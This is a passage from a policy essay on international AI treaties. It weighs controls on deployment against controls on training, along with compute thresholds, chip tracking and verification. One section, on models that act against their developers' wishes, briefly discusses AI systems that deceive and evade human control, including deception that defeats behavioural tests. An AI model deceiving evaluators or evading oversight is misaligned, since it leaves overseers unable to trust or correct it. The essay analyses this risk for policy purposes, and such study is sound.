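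Internal deployment for AI research is on the list because it can change the balance between countries before anyone outside the company knows. A developer that uses its best model to design the next one may advance much faster than its rivals expect. It may also find methods that need less compute, which would weaken the compute threshold that the training regime depends on. In response, ControlAI's brief would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems.

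ControlAI's ban, read literally, could cover an AI engineer using an ordinary coding assistant, including OpenAI staff using Astra. A treaty could set a narrower condition, such as notice before a model begins to run research projects with little human direction. But "little" would be difficult to define, and inspectors would have to learn how a company does its most secret work. The harm from a sudden advance could be very large, but this is a forecast, and governments have less evidence about it than about published weights.

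Very large-scale inference matters because the number of copies a country can run, and their speed, determine how much work its AI can do. Inspectors might approve a model that is useful to a single programmer, and a government might then run a hundred thousand copies of it to look for flaws in another country's power grid. More inference can also make each copy more capable, since models often solve harder problems when they reason for longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* records a dispute over whether compute thresholds should include inference.

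The scale of inference is a poor guide to its purpose, since a company that answers questions for a billion people also needs an enormous amount. A ceiling on a country's total would restrict this harmless use too, so Aguirre's measure, which counts only computation that contributes to the same output, is a better basis for a rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that, with serious effort, governments could check rules on deployment in data centres within a few years, but that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

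Reporting serious incidents requires less of governments than other international controls on deployment. The same model is often used in many countries, so a failure in one is a warning to the others, regardless of how much total harm past incidents have caused. Ho and colleagues recommend monitoring models after deployment because developers will not foresee every risk.

National reporting duties can miss important cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes how the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and fits frontier models badly. An incident that caused no physical damage could fall outside it. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or the infrastructure it runs on. Treaty members would need a common definition from the start,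 or each would report only what its own law covers.

The list leaves out some harms that clearly cross borders, such as fraud and propaganda. Its defenders must therefore rely on severity as well as geography, and accept that it leaves many smaller cross-border harms to national authorities. Ho and colleagues point to separate measures for some of these, such as the EU's Digital Services Act for disinformation. They also name keeping an appropriate scope among the main challenges for an international AI regulator, and a list of four items could easily grow.

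### Certifying countries instead of companies

International rules could cover deployment without an international official approving each product. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Once enough governments agreed on minimum standards for civilian AI, the organisation would check whether each country's laws included them and its regulators enforced them. National regulators would inspect companies and respond to violations. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set international standards for civil aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

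Member countries would enforce the agreement through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these penalties into its own law. The penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to organise to avoid them. Normally, governments have to organise a joint response to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the burden to the others.

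A system like this could cover deployment without many new institutions or procedures. The organisation might ask whether a country's regulator must approve the publication of dangerous weights, whether it knows how companies use their models internally, and whether it passes on reports of serious incidents. Each country would still write its own law and could set stricter rules than the minimum. A country with few AI experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, so joining need not cost much.

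But the trade penalty could affect far more of the economy than the rules do. A carmaker that designed a braking system with an uncertified country's AI might lose its foreign customers, even though no international rule covered cars. Customs officers would also struggle to tell from the finished car which model the engineers had used.

Certification works better against persistent neglect than against a single disastrous decision. If a national regulator allowed a company to publish a dangerous model, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, but copies would already be abroad. The international standard would have to require national approval in advance for decisions that nobody can reverse. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military and intelligence purposes, because they expect agreement there to be slower and harder. A defence ministry could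 therefore run inference at any scale without risking its country's certificate.

### Intrusion, secrecy and censorship

Critics object that controlling deployment would require governments to watch how people use computers. Aguirre replies that chip-making is so concentrated that compute caps would place duties on a handful of firms and leave most computer owners alone. Monitoring could use telemetry, in which chips automatically report how much computation they perform, without giving access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it recorded nothing else. Companies already accept remote control of hardware in other settings. Apple can lock a stolen phone, and IBM sells computers with extra capacity that customers can unlock later.

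This answer works well for the caps, which depend on counting FLOP, but less well for the rest of Aguirre's plan. A regulator can't judge a safety case from a FLOP count, and the audits he wants include tests in which specialists examine a model's internals. The plan would therefore still require inspections of developers, though not of ordinary users.

Aguirre admits that the reply will also weaken with time. He put the price of the smallest cluster that would need permission, about 100 of Nvidia's newest B200 chips, at roughly $5 million in early 2025. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster of the same speed would cost a tenth as much after about six and a half years:

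0.7^6.5 ≈ 0.1

Many universities and small businesses could afford $500,000. Governments would then have to monitor many more owners or raise the speed threshold, even though better algorithms might be a reason to lower it. Aguirre also concedes that his system resembles nationalising computing power, but he thinks this is much safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

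Commercial secrecy is a harder problem for deployment than for training, because rules on internal use concern how a company works from day to day. Trager and colleagues rely on national regulators, and states with leading developers could design theirs to protect industrial secrets. The international organisation would also need safeguards against members using it to spy.

National inspections give other governments less assurance. If American officials alone inspect American companies, China has to trust them to do it properly, and the United States has to trust Chinese officials in the same way. The joint inspections in MIRI's draft would avoid this problem. For incident reports, trust in a national regulator may be enough, since a false report does limited damage. Such trust is much less likely to satisfy a government that suspects its rival of secretly using AI to build a decisive military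 lead.

Some people worry that a body with power over deployment would eventually censor what AI systems can say. OpenAI's proposal excludes that subject from the agency's mandate. Aguirre's caps apply mainly to hardware, so officials enforcing them would have no reason to read anyone's conversations. He also expects countries to adopt different rules for widespread but less acute harms.

Neither reply removes the problem entirely. Some of what an AI might say, such as instructions for making a pathogen, could plausibly lead to catastrophe, and an agency responsible for existential risk would want companies to block it. But a government that wanted to silence its critics might describe their views as a threat to public safety. A treaty could reduce this danger by naming the capabilities it covers, such as help with biological weapons, and by stating that political, religious and artistic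 expression falls outside the agency's powers.

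## The case for regulating uses nationally without an international training regime

Some researchers would put neither training nor deployment under an international regime. They argue that a model's danger depends mainly on how people use it and how well potential victims are protected. If they are right, training is the wrong stage to regulate, even nationally, and the rules that matter are the ones national authorities already write for hospitals, banks, email providers and laboratories.

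In an interview in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Veale, a technology law scholar at University College London, said that safety comes from how organisations use AI systems and fit them into their work. He doubted that an international agency could ever be detailed enough to deal with this. Robert Gorwa, Veale's co-author on a paper about AI governance, warned in the same interview that global frameworks can prevent national rules, because their backers can tell legislators that somebody is already handling the problem.

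### The argument from context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which argues that most questions about safety make no sense until someone specifies where and how a model will be used. Its main example is phishing. A fraudster asks a model for an email that warns an employee about an urgent deadline and tells them to open an attachment. The email is ordinary, and the model never processes the malicious attachment. A developer could prevent this only by making the model refuse to write emails, which would also stop legitimate businesses from using it. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites work better, and they work just as well against messages written by people.

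Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of a terrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. The hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it, and governments can obstruct those steps directly.

Inspectors of a training run would have even less information about context than the model has, since they work before it has any users. But the argument shows only that nobody can certify a model as safe from misuse. Models still differ in how much they could help a criminal, and one that can carry out a whole cyberattack is more dangerous in almost any setting than one that can only write the opening email. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside testers to look for such abilities so that defenders get early warning. A duty to report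 large training runs would help those testers decide which models to examine.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It also allows exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, reasonably argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

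### Models that act against their developers' wishes

The argument from context is much weaker for a model that evades human control. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this an "upstream" problem because it doesn't belong to any particular application. Unlike in the phishing case, where a person hides a bad intention from the model, the bad tendency is in the model itself, and the developer copies it into every product. A bank regulator and a medical regulator would meet the same fault, and neither could correct it. The harm might also start during internal deployment, before the model reached a sector that either supervises.

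In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They also expect organisations to trust AI systems only gradually, so that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job.

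Neither point is reassuring enough to settle policy. Astronomers had seven years to take their measurements, but governments may have to decide about AI before the research is finished. Trusting a model gradually works only if early tests show how it will behave later, and a deceptive model would defeat those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can tackle with methods such as examining a model's internals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes their assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

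Context still matters for such a model, which can do less damage without passwords or internet access. But the developer controls that context at first, as OpenAI did when it tested and monitored Astra inside the company. This is a reason to regulate developers as well as users, but a weaker reason for a training treaty, because counting FLOP doesn't reveal a model's tendencies. A treaty would need to limit what developers build or require testing that could reveal those tendencies.

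Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since said that the whole framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan to test for this regularly. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. These tests measure whether agents can do open-ended research, but AI could speed up a laboratory's work well before they can, with people still in charge. A discontinuity would probably start inside a developer, so regulators of hospitals and banks would be among the last to notice it.

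### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with non-proliferation, which uses measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. An international cap on training would be a strong form of non-proliferation.

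Opponents of an international training regime argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that the regime would leave fewer suppliers, so one flaw could affect everybody, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if somebody stole a model's weights.

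*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives examples of what they would do instead. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward people who report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long found software vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They admit, however, that early internet worms upset the balance for a time and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

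The great advantage of resilience is that a country can screen its own DNA orders and repair its own hospital computers without anyone else's consent. These measures give it some protection wherever an attack comes from and whichever model the attacker uses. But the work requires money and competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little of it, and many poorer countries would find it harder.

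They also argue that non-proliferation buys very little time, because widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for the open-weight model GLM-5.3 is roughly consistent with this. But that estimate reflects a world in which developers in every country are free to train. If a treaty stopped everyone from training above some level, open models would stop advancing too, at least until better methods allowed more capable models to be trained below that level. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence against restrictions by one country than against a worldwide cap. The better objections to a cap are that it would need unprecedented cooperation and increasingly intrusive enforcement.

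Even a few months can help if defenders use them to fix flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, and regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly modest intervention that could give defenders more time.

Most of their proposals would help however AI develops. They acknowledge that a few, including promoting open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would come too late for any model weights already published.

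*AI as Normal Technology* also offers a reason why countries may not need a treaty to keep them from competing on lax rules. Accidents from careless use mostly hurt people nearby, so each government has its own reasons to prevent them. The essay compares AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. However, fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI and cyberattacks on other countries from this argument, and those are among the cases where governments have most reason to want an agreement.

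### Whether training compute predicts risk

Another objection to training rules concerns their use of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably fail. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, at the time. Cohere drew on her essay in *The Limits of Thresholds* to advise policymakers.

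Hooker pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score of any model with up to 13 billion parameters doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Better data and training methods explained much of the gain. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A small model can take a great deal of compute if it is trained for longer.

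Her other objections are harder to answer:

- Two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.
- Researchers can predict how accurately a larger model will guess the next piece of text, but often not which abilities it will gain.
- Real products combine several models and tools, and the rules didn't say whose compute to count.
- President Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model exceeded it sixfold without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the rule by keeping biological data below half of the total.

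Improvements made after the main training run add to the difficulty. Hooker cited an estimate that they can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with half the European threshold would perform like one trained with ten times the threshold:

20 × (5 × 10^24 FLOP) = 10^26 FLOP

Heim and Koessler (2024) replied within months in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but say that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. They see it as an initial filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models then determine what precautions the developer must take. They compare it with the threshold in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without assuming that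 all such platforms are harmful.

They describe compute as the first link in a chain. More compute generally means fewer prediction errors, which generally means greater abilities, which generally mean greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. As an illustration, if each pair of neighbouring quantities had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected them, the correlation between compute and risk would be

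0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Such a measure is good enough for deciding which models to examine, but a poor basis for deciding what to forbid. Heim and Koessler say that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Their reply is therefore a much stronger defense of a treaty that makes developers report large training runs than of a ban like MIRI's, under which crossing the threshold is enough to prohibit a run.

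A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but not the index that Hooker proposes instead. She would rank each year's models by combining compute with other measures, such as tests for particular dangers, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Those tests require a finished model. A percentile also fixes the share of models that regulators examine, however many are dangerous. If developers released 200 models in a year and 50 could help someone make a pathogen, a 10% rule would cover at most 20 of them. The proposal still improves on a fixed threshold in some ways, because it adjusts automatically and always covers some models already in use. It also shows that Hooker objects more to a bad measure than to regulating models.

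Later work has confirmed her doubts about compute thresholds but mostly kept them as a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds an imprecise way to preselect models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, because those have consistently been the frontier language models.

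*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy use of inference could give a model below a training threshold the capabilities of models above it. This has limits, because a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. But a threshold that counted inference would depend on how people used the model, which is much harder to regulate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but can't govern what happens afterwards.

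Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They gave it partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. SemiAnalysis reports that post-training has since driven long periods of progress at OpenAI. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pretraining might become less important, but they expected the change to be gradual.

### Waiting for a reason to agree

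*The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that states have too little incentive to agree in advance, whatever the treaty covers. The United States can regulate its own companies, wants little from other countries on AI policy, and would distrust a process led by China. Other countries have neither the leverage nor the expertise to constrain the United States or China, and inspections would expose secrets both guard closely. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. The paper cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products and nearly failed when AI became politically important during the negotiations.

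Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements, made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. A pathogen designed with AI or the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue state might prompt one. Researchers should prepare by drafting short, separable measures that leaders could adopt at a crisis summit, and by making sure officials in countries such as India, Qatar and Switzerland understand the technology.

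This is a claim about politics, and someone who accepts it can still think a treaty would be valuable. Leicht accepts that international action would be the best way to prevent many of the gravest harms. The argument about American incentives assumes that the United States doesn't want to slow its own developers. If it did, it would need China to slow down too, as Scher and colleagues argue.

Reacting late also does not favour rules on use over rules on training. Leicht's main precedents both controlled production. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of warships, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the enrichment of uranium. A crisis over AI could just as easily lead to limits on training.

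The greater difficulty is that some preparations take years. Diplomats can draft a clause in advance and hold it until it is needed, but they can't quickly produce a register of chips or a trained inspectorate. Without these, governments at a crisis summit could agree only on promises that nobody could check. Waiting also offers no remedy if the first disaster is irreversible.

### Agreement with the training-only view

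People who oppose a treaty on AI training and people who want a treaty limited to training would both leave release and use to each country, so they would rely on much the same national laws against fraud, discrimination and medical error. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but they say that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute and that rules for applications should deal with problems such as bias in hiring.

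Ansari's findings give some support to keeping these controls national. He rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, and found that major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. They work when the company running the model cooperates, which a national regulator can often compel. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, so a treaty partner could not rely on them.

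The two views differ on what governments should do before a model exists, and how much they differ depends on the treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer rules on use, but they make an exception for transparency requirements on developers. A treaty that only required reports of large training runs would be close to that exception, and a government could sign it and still spend heavily on resilience. A cap on training would be harder to reconcile with their view, because they want defenders to have more capable models and a cap could prevent that.

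## Whether training is easier to observe than deployment

A duty to report large training runs and a cap on their size both fail if governments can't detect undeclared runs. Supporters of a training-only regime say that outsiders can observe training far more easily than deployment because training takes many more chips. This is true of a frontier training run compared with a single copy of a finished model, but much less true of training and deployment in general.

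### How many chips each activity needs

Estimating a run's compute from its chips also requires their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they achieve in practice:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and 40% is a reasonable figure for utilisation. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, then takes 1,000 chips about a month:

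10^24 FLOP ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A run a hundred times larger takes 30,000 chips about three months:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 96 days

Running a finished model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are the weights that the model uses to process it. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and handles a billion tokens a day, or 10,000 for each of 100,000 people. It would need

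2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^9 tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At the same 40% utilisation, six chips could supply that.

The training examples assume that every chip works without interruption, and they exclude the failed runs and experiments before a final run. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the training times. Six chips would be enough to serve the model only under ideal conditions, because chips that generate text often wait for data from memory, demand varies over the day, and long conversations take extra computation. The whole model must also fit in memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the largest open models, at about a terabyte, need at least 13. A real service might use several times as many chips as the example, but that is still tens of chips, compared with 30,000 for training.

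By contrast, if a billion people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the same model would need about 58,000 chips running every day, almost twice as many as the larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Purchases of that size are hard to hide, whether the chips are used for training or deployment.

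### Finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware treaty into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from prohibited work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as dangerous models came to need less compute.

Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs a large cooling plant, which is unusual for a fairly small building. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish the real limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence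 agencies may do better than published research.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough that investigators could check them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and millions of other businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

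The 30,000-chip run in the example would draw about 30 megawatts, well within what satellites can detect. The 1,000-chip run would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the minimum they can detect. Satellites could therefore help considerably in monitoring a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but very little if the threshold were 10^24. Even the larger run might go undetected, because a developer willing to wait longer would need fewer chips.

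Public records fill some of the gap. Epoch AI has located the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. A determined search could locate more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

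A million chips is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but not a reassuring one. These chips probably belong to many different owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. But Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state concealed it, although a site near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Following the chips instead

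If satellites can't find a 1,000-chip cluster, checking compliance with a low-threshold treaty requires knowing where the chips are. MIRI recommends tracking chips before data centres, partly because many data centres never train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that several sites can work together on one training run.

This method is strong for new chips. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a registered site, and in the worst case governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would keep working however low the threshold fell, at least until someone could build a secret chip factory. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. A cluster of a thousand chips is 0.005% of the world's stock. A register that accounted for 99.9% of existing chips would still miss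 about 20,000, enough for twenty such clusters if one buyer could gather them. The longer governments put off tracking, the more chips they will have to find later.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away:

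300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2 = 300 km

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method depends on each chip's identifying key staying secret, and existing chips may not be secure enough against a capable government that possesses them.

None of this favours training over deployment, because most chips that can run AI can also train it, as MIRI points out.

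### Training on many small sites

Counting chips matters even more if a developer doesn't need to put them in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could get around the draft agreement from MIRI, where Rahman works, by training a large model on many clusters, each below the draft's limit of 16 H100s and linked only by ordinary internet connections.

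Rahman built a simulator that converts the total computation at all the sites into the amount that would produce an equally good model at a single well-designed site. It deducts for the efficiency lost when sites work separately and combine their results only from time to time. It also deducts for model size, because small sites have little memory and may have to train a smaller model than the available compute would justify. Rahman calibrated the simulator on published experiments and used it to look for the cheapest hardware that would reach each legal threshold within about two years.

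| Threshold | Where it comes from | Cost of hardware | Useful share of the computation | Equivalent compute at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft ban | $1.6 million | 78% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 23% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law on frontier developers, SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 8% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The useful share is the product of the two deductions. For the largest run, for example, it is 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 8%.

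Between the top and bottom rows, the developer spends about 2,400 times as much for a run worth only 16 times as much. Distributed training is therefore a serious threat to a treaty with a very low threshold, since many companies could afford $1.6 million. It is a much smaller threat to a treaty that targets the frontier, since only a state or a very rich company could spend $3.8 billion on hardware, and it would also have to keep thousands of sites secret.

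The simulator's own figures cast doubt on Rahman's conclusion that this kind of training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. The largest run in the table is equivalent to about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-5, and less than a twentieth of its estimate for Grok-3. Rahman argues that the deduction for model size is too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose small models that are cheap to run. But this run is not a moderate case, because it would train its model on about 50 times the ideal amount of data.

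The evidence is also better for small runs than for large ones. The biggest real training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the run in the first row would need only about twice that. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 groups of chips, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many. Rahman is confident that developers could cross the existing thresholds but much less confident about the exact figures for the largest runs.

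The two-year limit shows an awkward side effect of a successful treaty. A developer normally gains little from a very long training run, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting, in which the three growth rates are continuous yearly rates:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

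At today's rates of progress, that gives

1 ÷ (0.32 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.37 years, or about 4.5 months

If a treaty slowed all three to the rates that Rahman assumes, it would give

1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) = 2 years

The treaty would make a slow secret project worthwhile because it would slow everyone else down. But a slow project would also give investigators more time to discover it, and Rahman expects the risk of exposure to push some violators towards shorter training runs.

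Rahman mainly proposes a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, and a rule that requires clusters to be registered based on their memory as well as their speed. The chip register would be especially effective because distributed training wastes so much computation that a violator has to obtain many more chips. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to reveal distributed training.

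### How falling compute requirements affect detection

A training run that outsiders can see today may not stay visible as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that both Rahman and Scher and colleagues use, the run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink as follows if it still took 96 days:

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same ability | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30 megawatts |
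| 1 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |

After one year, the run would be at the limit of what satellites can detect. If efficiency instead rose sixtyfold each year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, the run would need only 500 chips by then. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from better post-training.

Chips also get cheaper. Rahman estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of training a model to a given ability by a factor of about 4.1 a year (3 × 1.37). At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.4 million three years later.

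Running costs are falling as well, though estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one in which the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Another estimate is a yearly fall of 24.5 times on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 times on a harder one. Prices reflect competition and cheaper chips as well as better methods, so these figures don't directly show how much less hardware is needed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several common tests. Such tests may not reflect dangerous skills very well, but if they do even roughly, then soon after an ability appears at the frontier, people can use it on a home computer that no treaty would register.

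Lowering the threshold each year to keep pace would cover smaller and smaller sites, which are harder for investigators to find. Restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, could provide more time, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much.

### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors need to find the chips and also check whether their owners are following the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes checking training and checking inference in data centres as equally promising, given about five years of serious effort.

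The proposed method is also much the same for training and inference. Before starting, a company submits a plan, which for training lists the data, algorithm and settings, and for inference lists the model, the hardware and the uses the company will allow. During the work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the company to a particular set of records without revealing them. Later, the company takes the records to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard. Software there confirms that the records match the codes, checks them against the rules and reports only the result, so neither government sees the other's secrets.

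*Verification for International AI Governance* nevertheless considers deployment generally harder to regulate, for four reasons:

- Whether a use is acceptable depends on its context, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue.
- Checking use exposes more private and secret information than checking training.
- A small amount of use could be enough to help build a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of it.
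- Most ways of proving that a model produced a given answer are many times slower than producing the answer.

Random sampling goes a long way towards solving the last of these. The company commits to its records first, and only then do inspectors choose which ones to check. If a company had switched off a required safety filter for 1% of its traffic, 300 random checks would very probably reveal it, as in Shavit's scheme for training. But sampling is almost useless against rare misuse. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day and 100 of them help someone to build a weapon. Inspectors who examined a million requests at random would find at least one of the 100 with a probability of only

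1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

An international body could thus check whether a large provider follows an agreed policy, but it couldn't promise to catch every dangerous user. The simplest policy would let registered chips run only models that have passed the required tests. To verify compliance, inspectors might need only a digital fingerprint of each model and a list of the chips that run it, so they wouldn't have to read anyone's conversations.

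*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats training and deployment together. It covers any activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide evidence on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential checking | Unsolved technical problems, and some older chips may need replacing |
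| Devices on the links between chips | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for a site's whole capacity | Inspectors need a trusted place to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
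| Interviews with staff | Bring out inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's help | Third countries can't easily confirm it |

Several imperfect layers can be effective together. If a violator had an even chance of getting past each of the six layers, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting past them all (0.5^6). But the first three layers exist only in part, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. With only the last three layers, the violator's chance would rise to 1 in 8.

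*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found a similar gap when it rated 20 mechanisms for readiness. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and visits to data centres. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters that count FLOP inside the chip and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are the least developed. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If efficiency tripled each year, matching today's abilities would take about 400 times less compute (3^5.5) by the earlier date.

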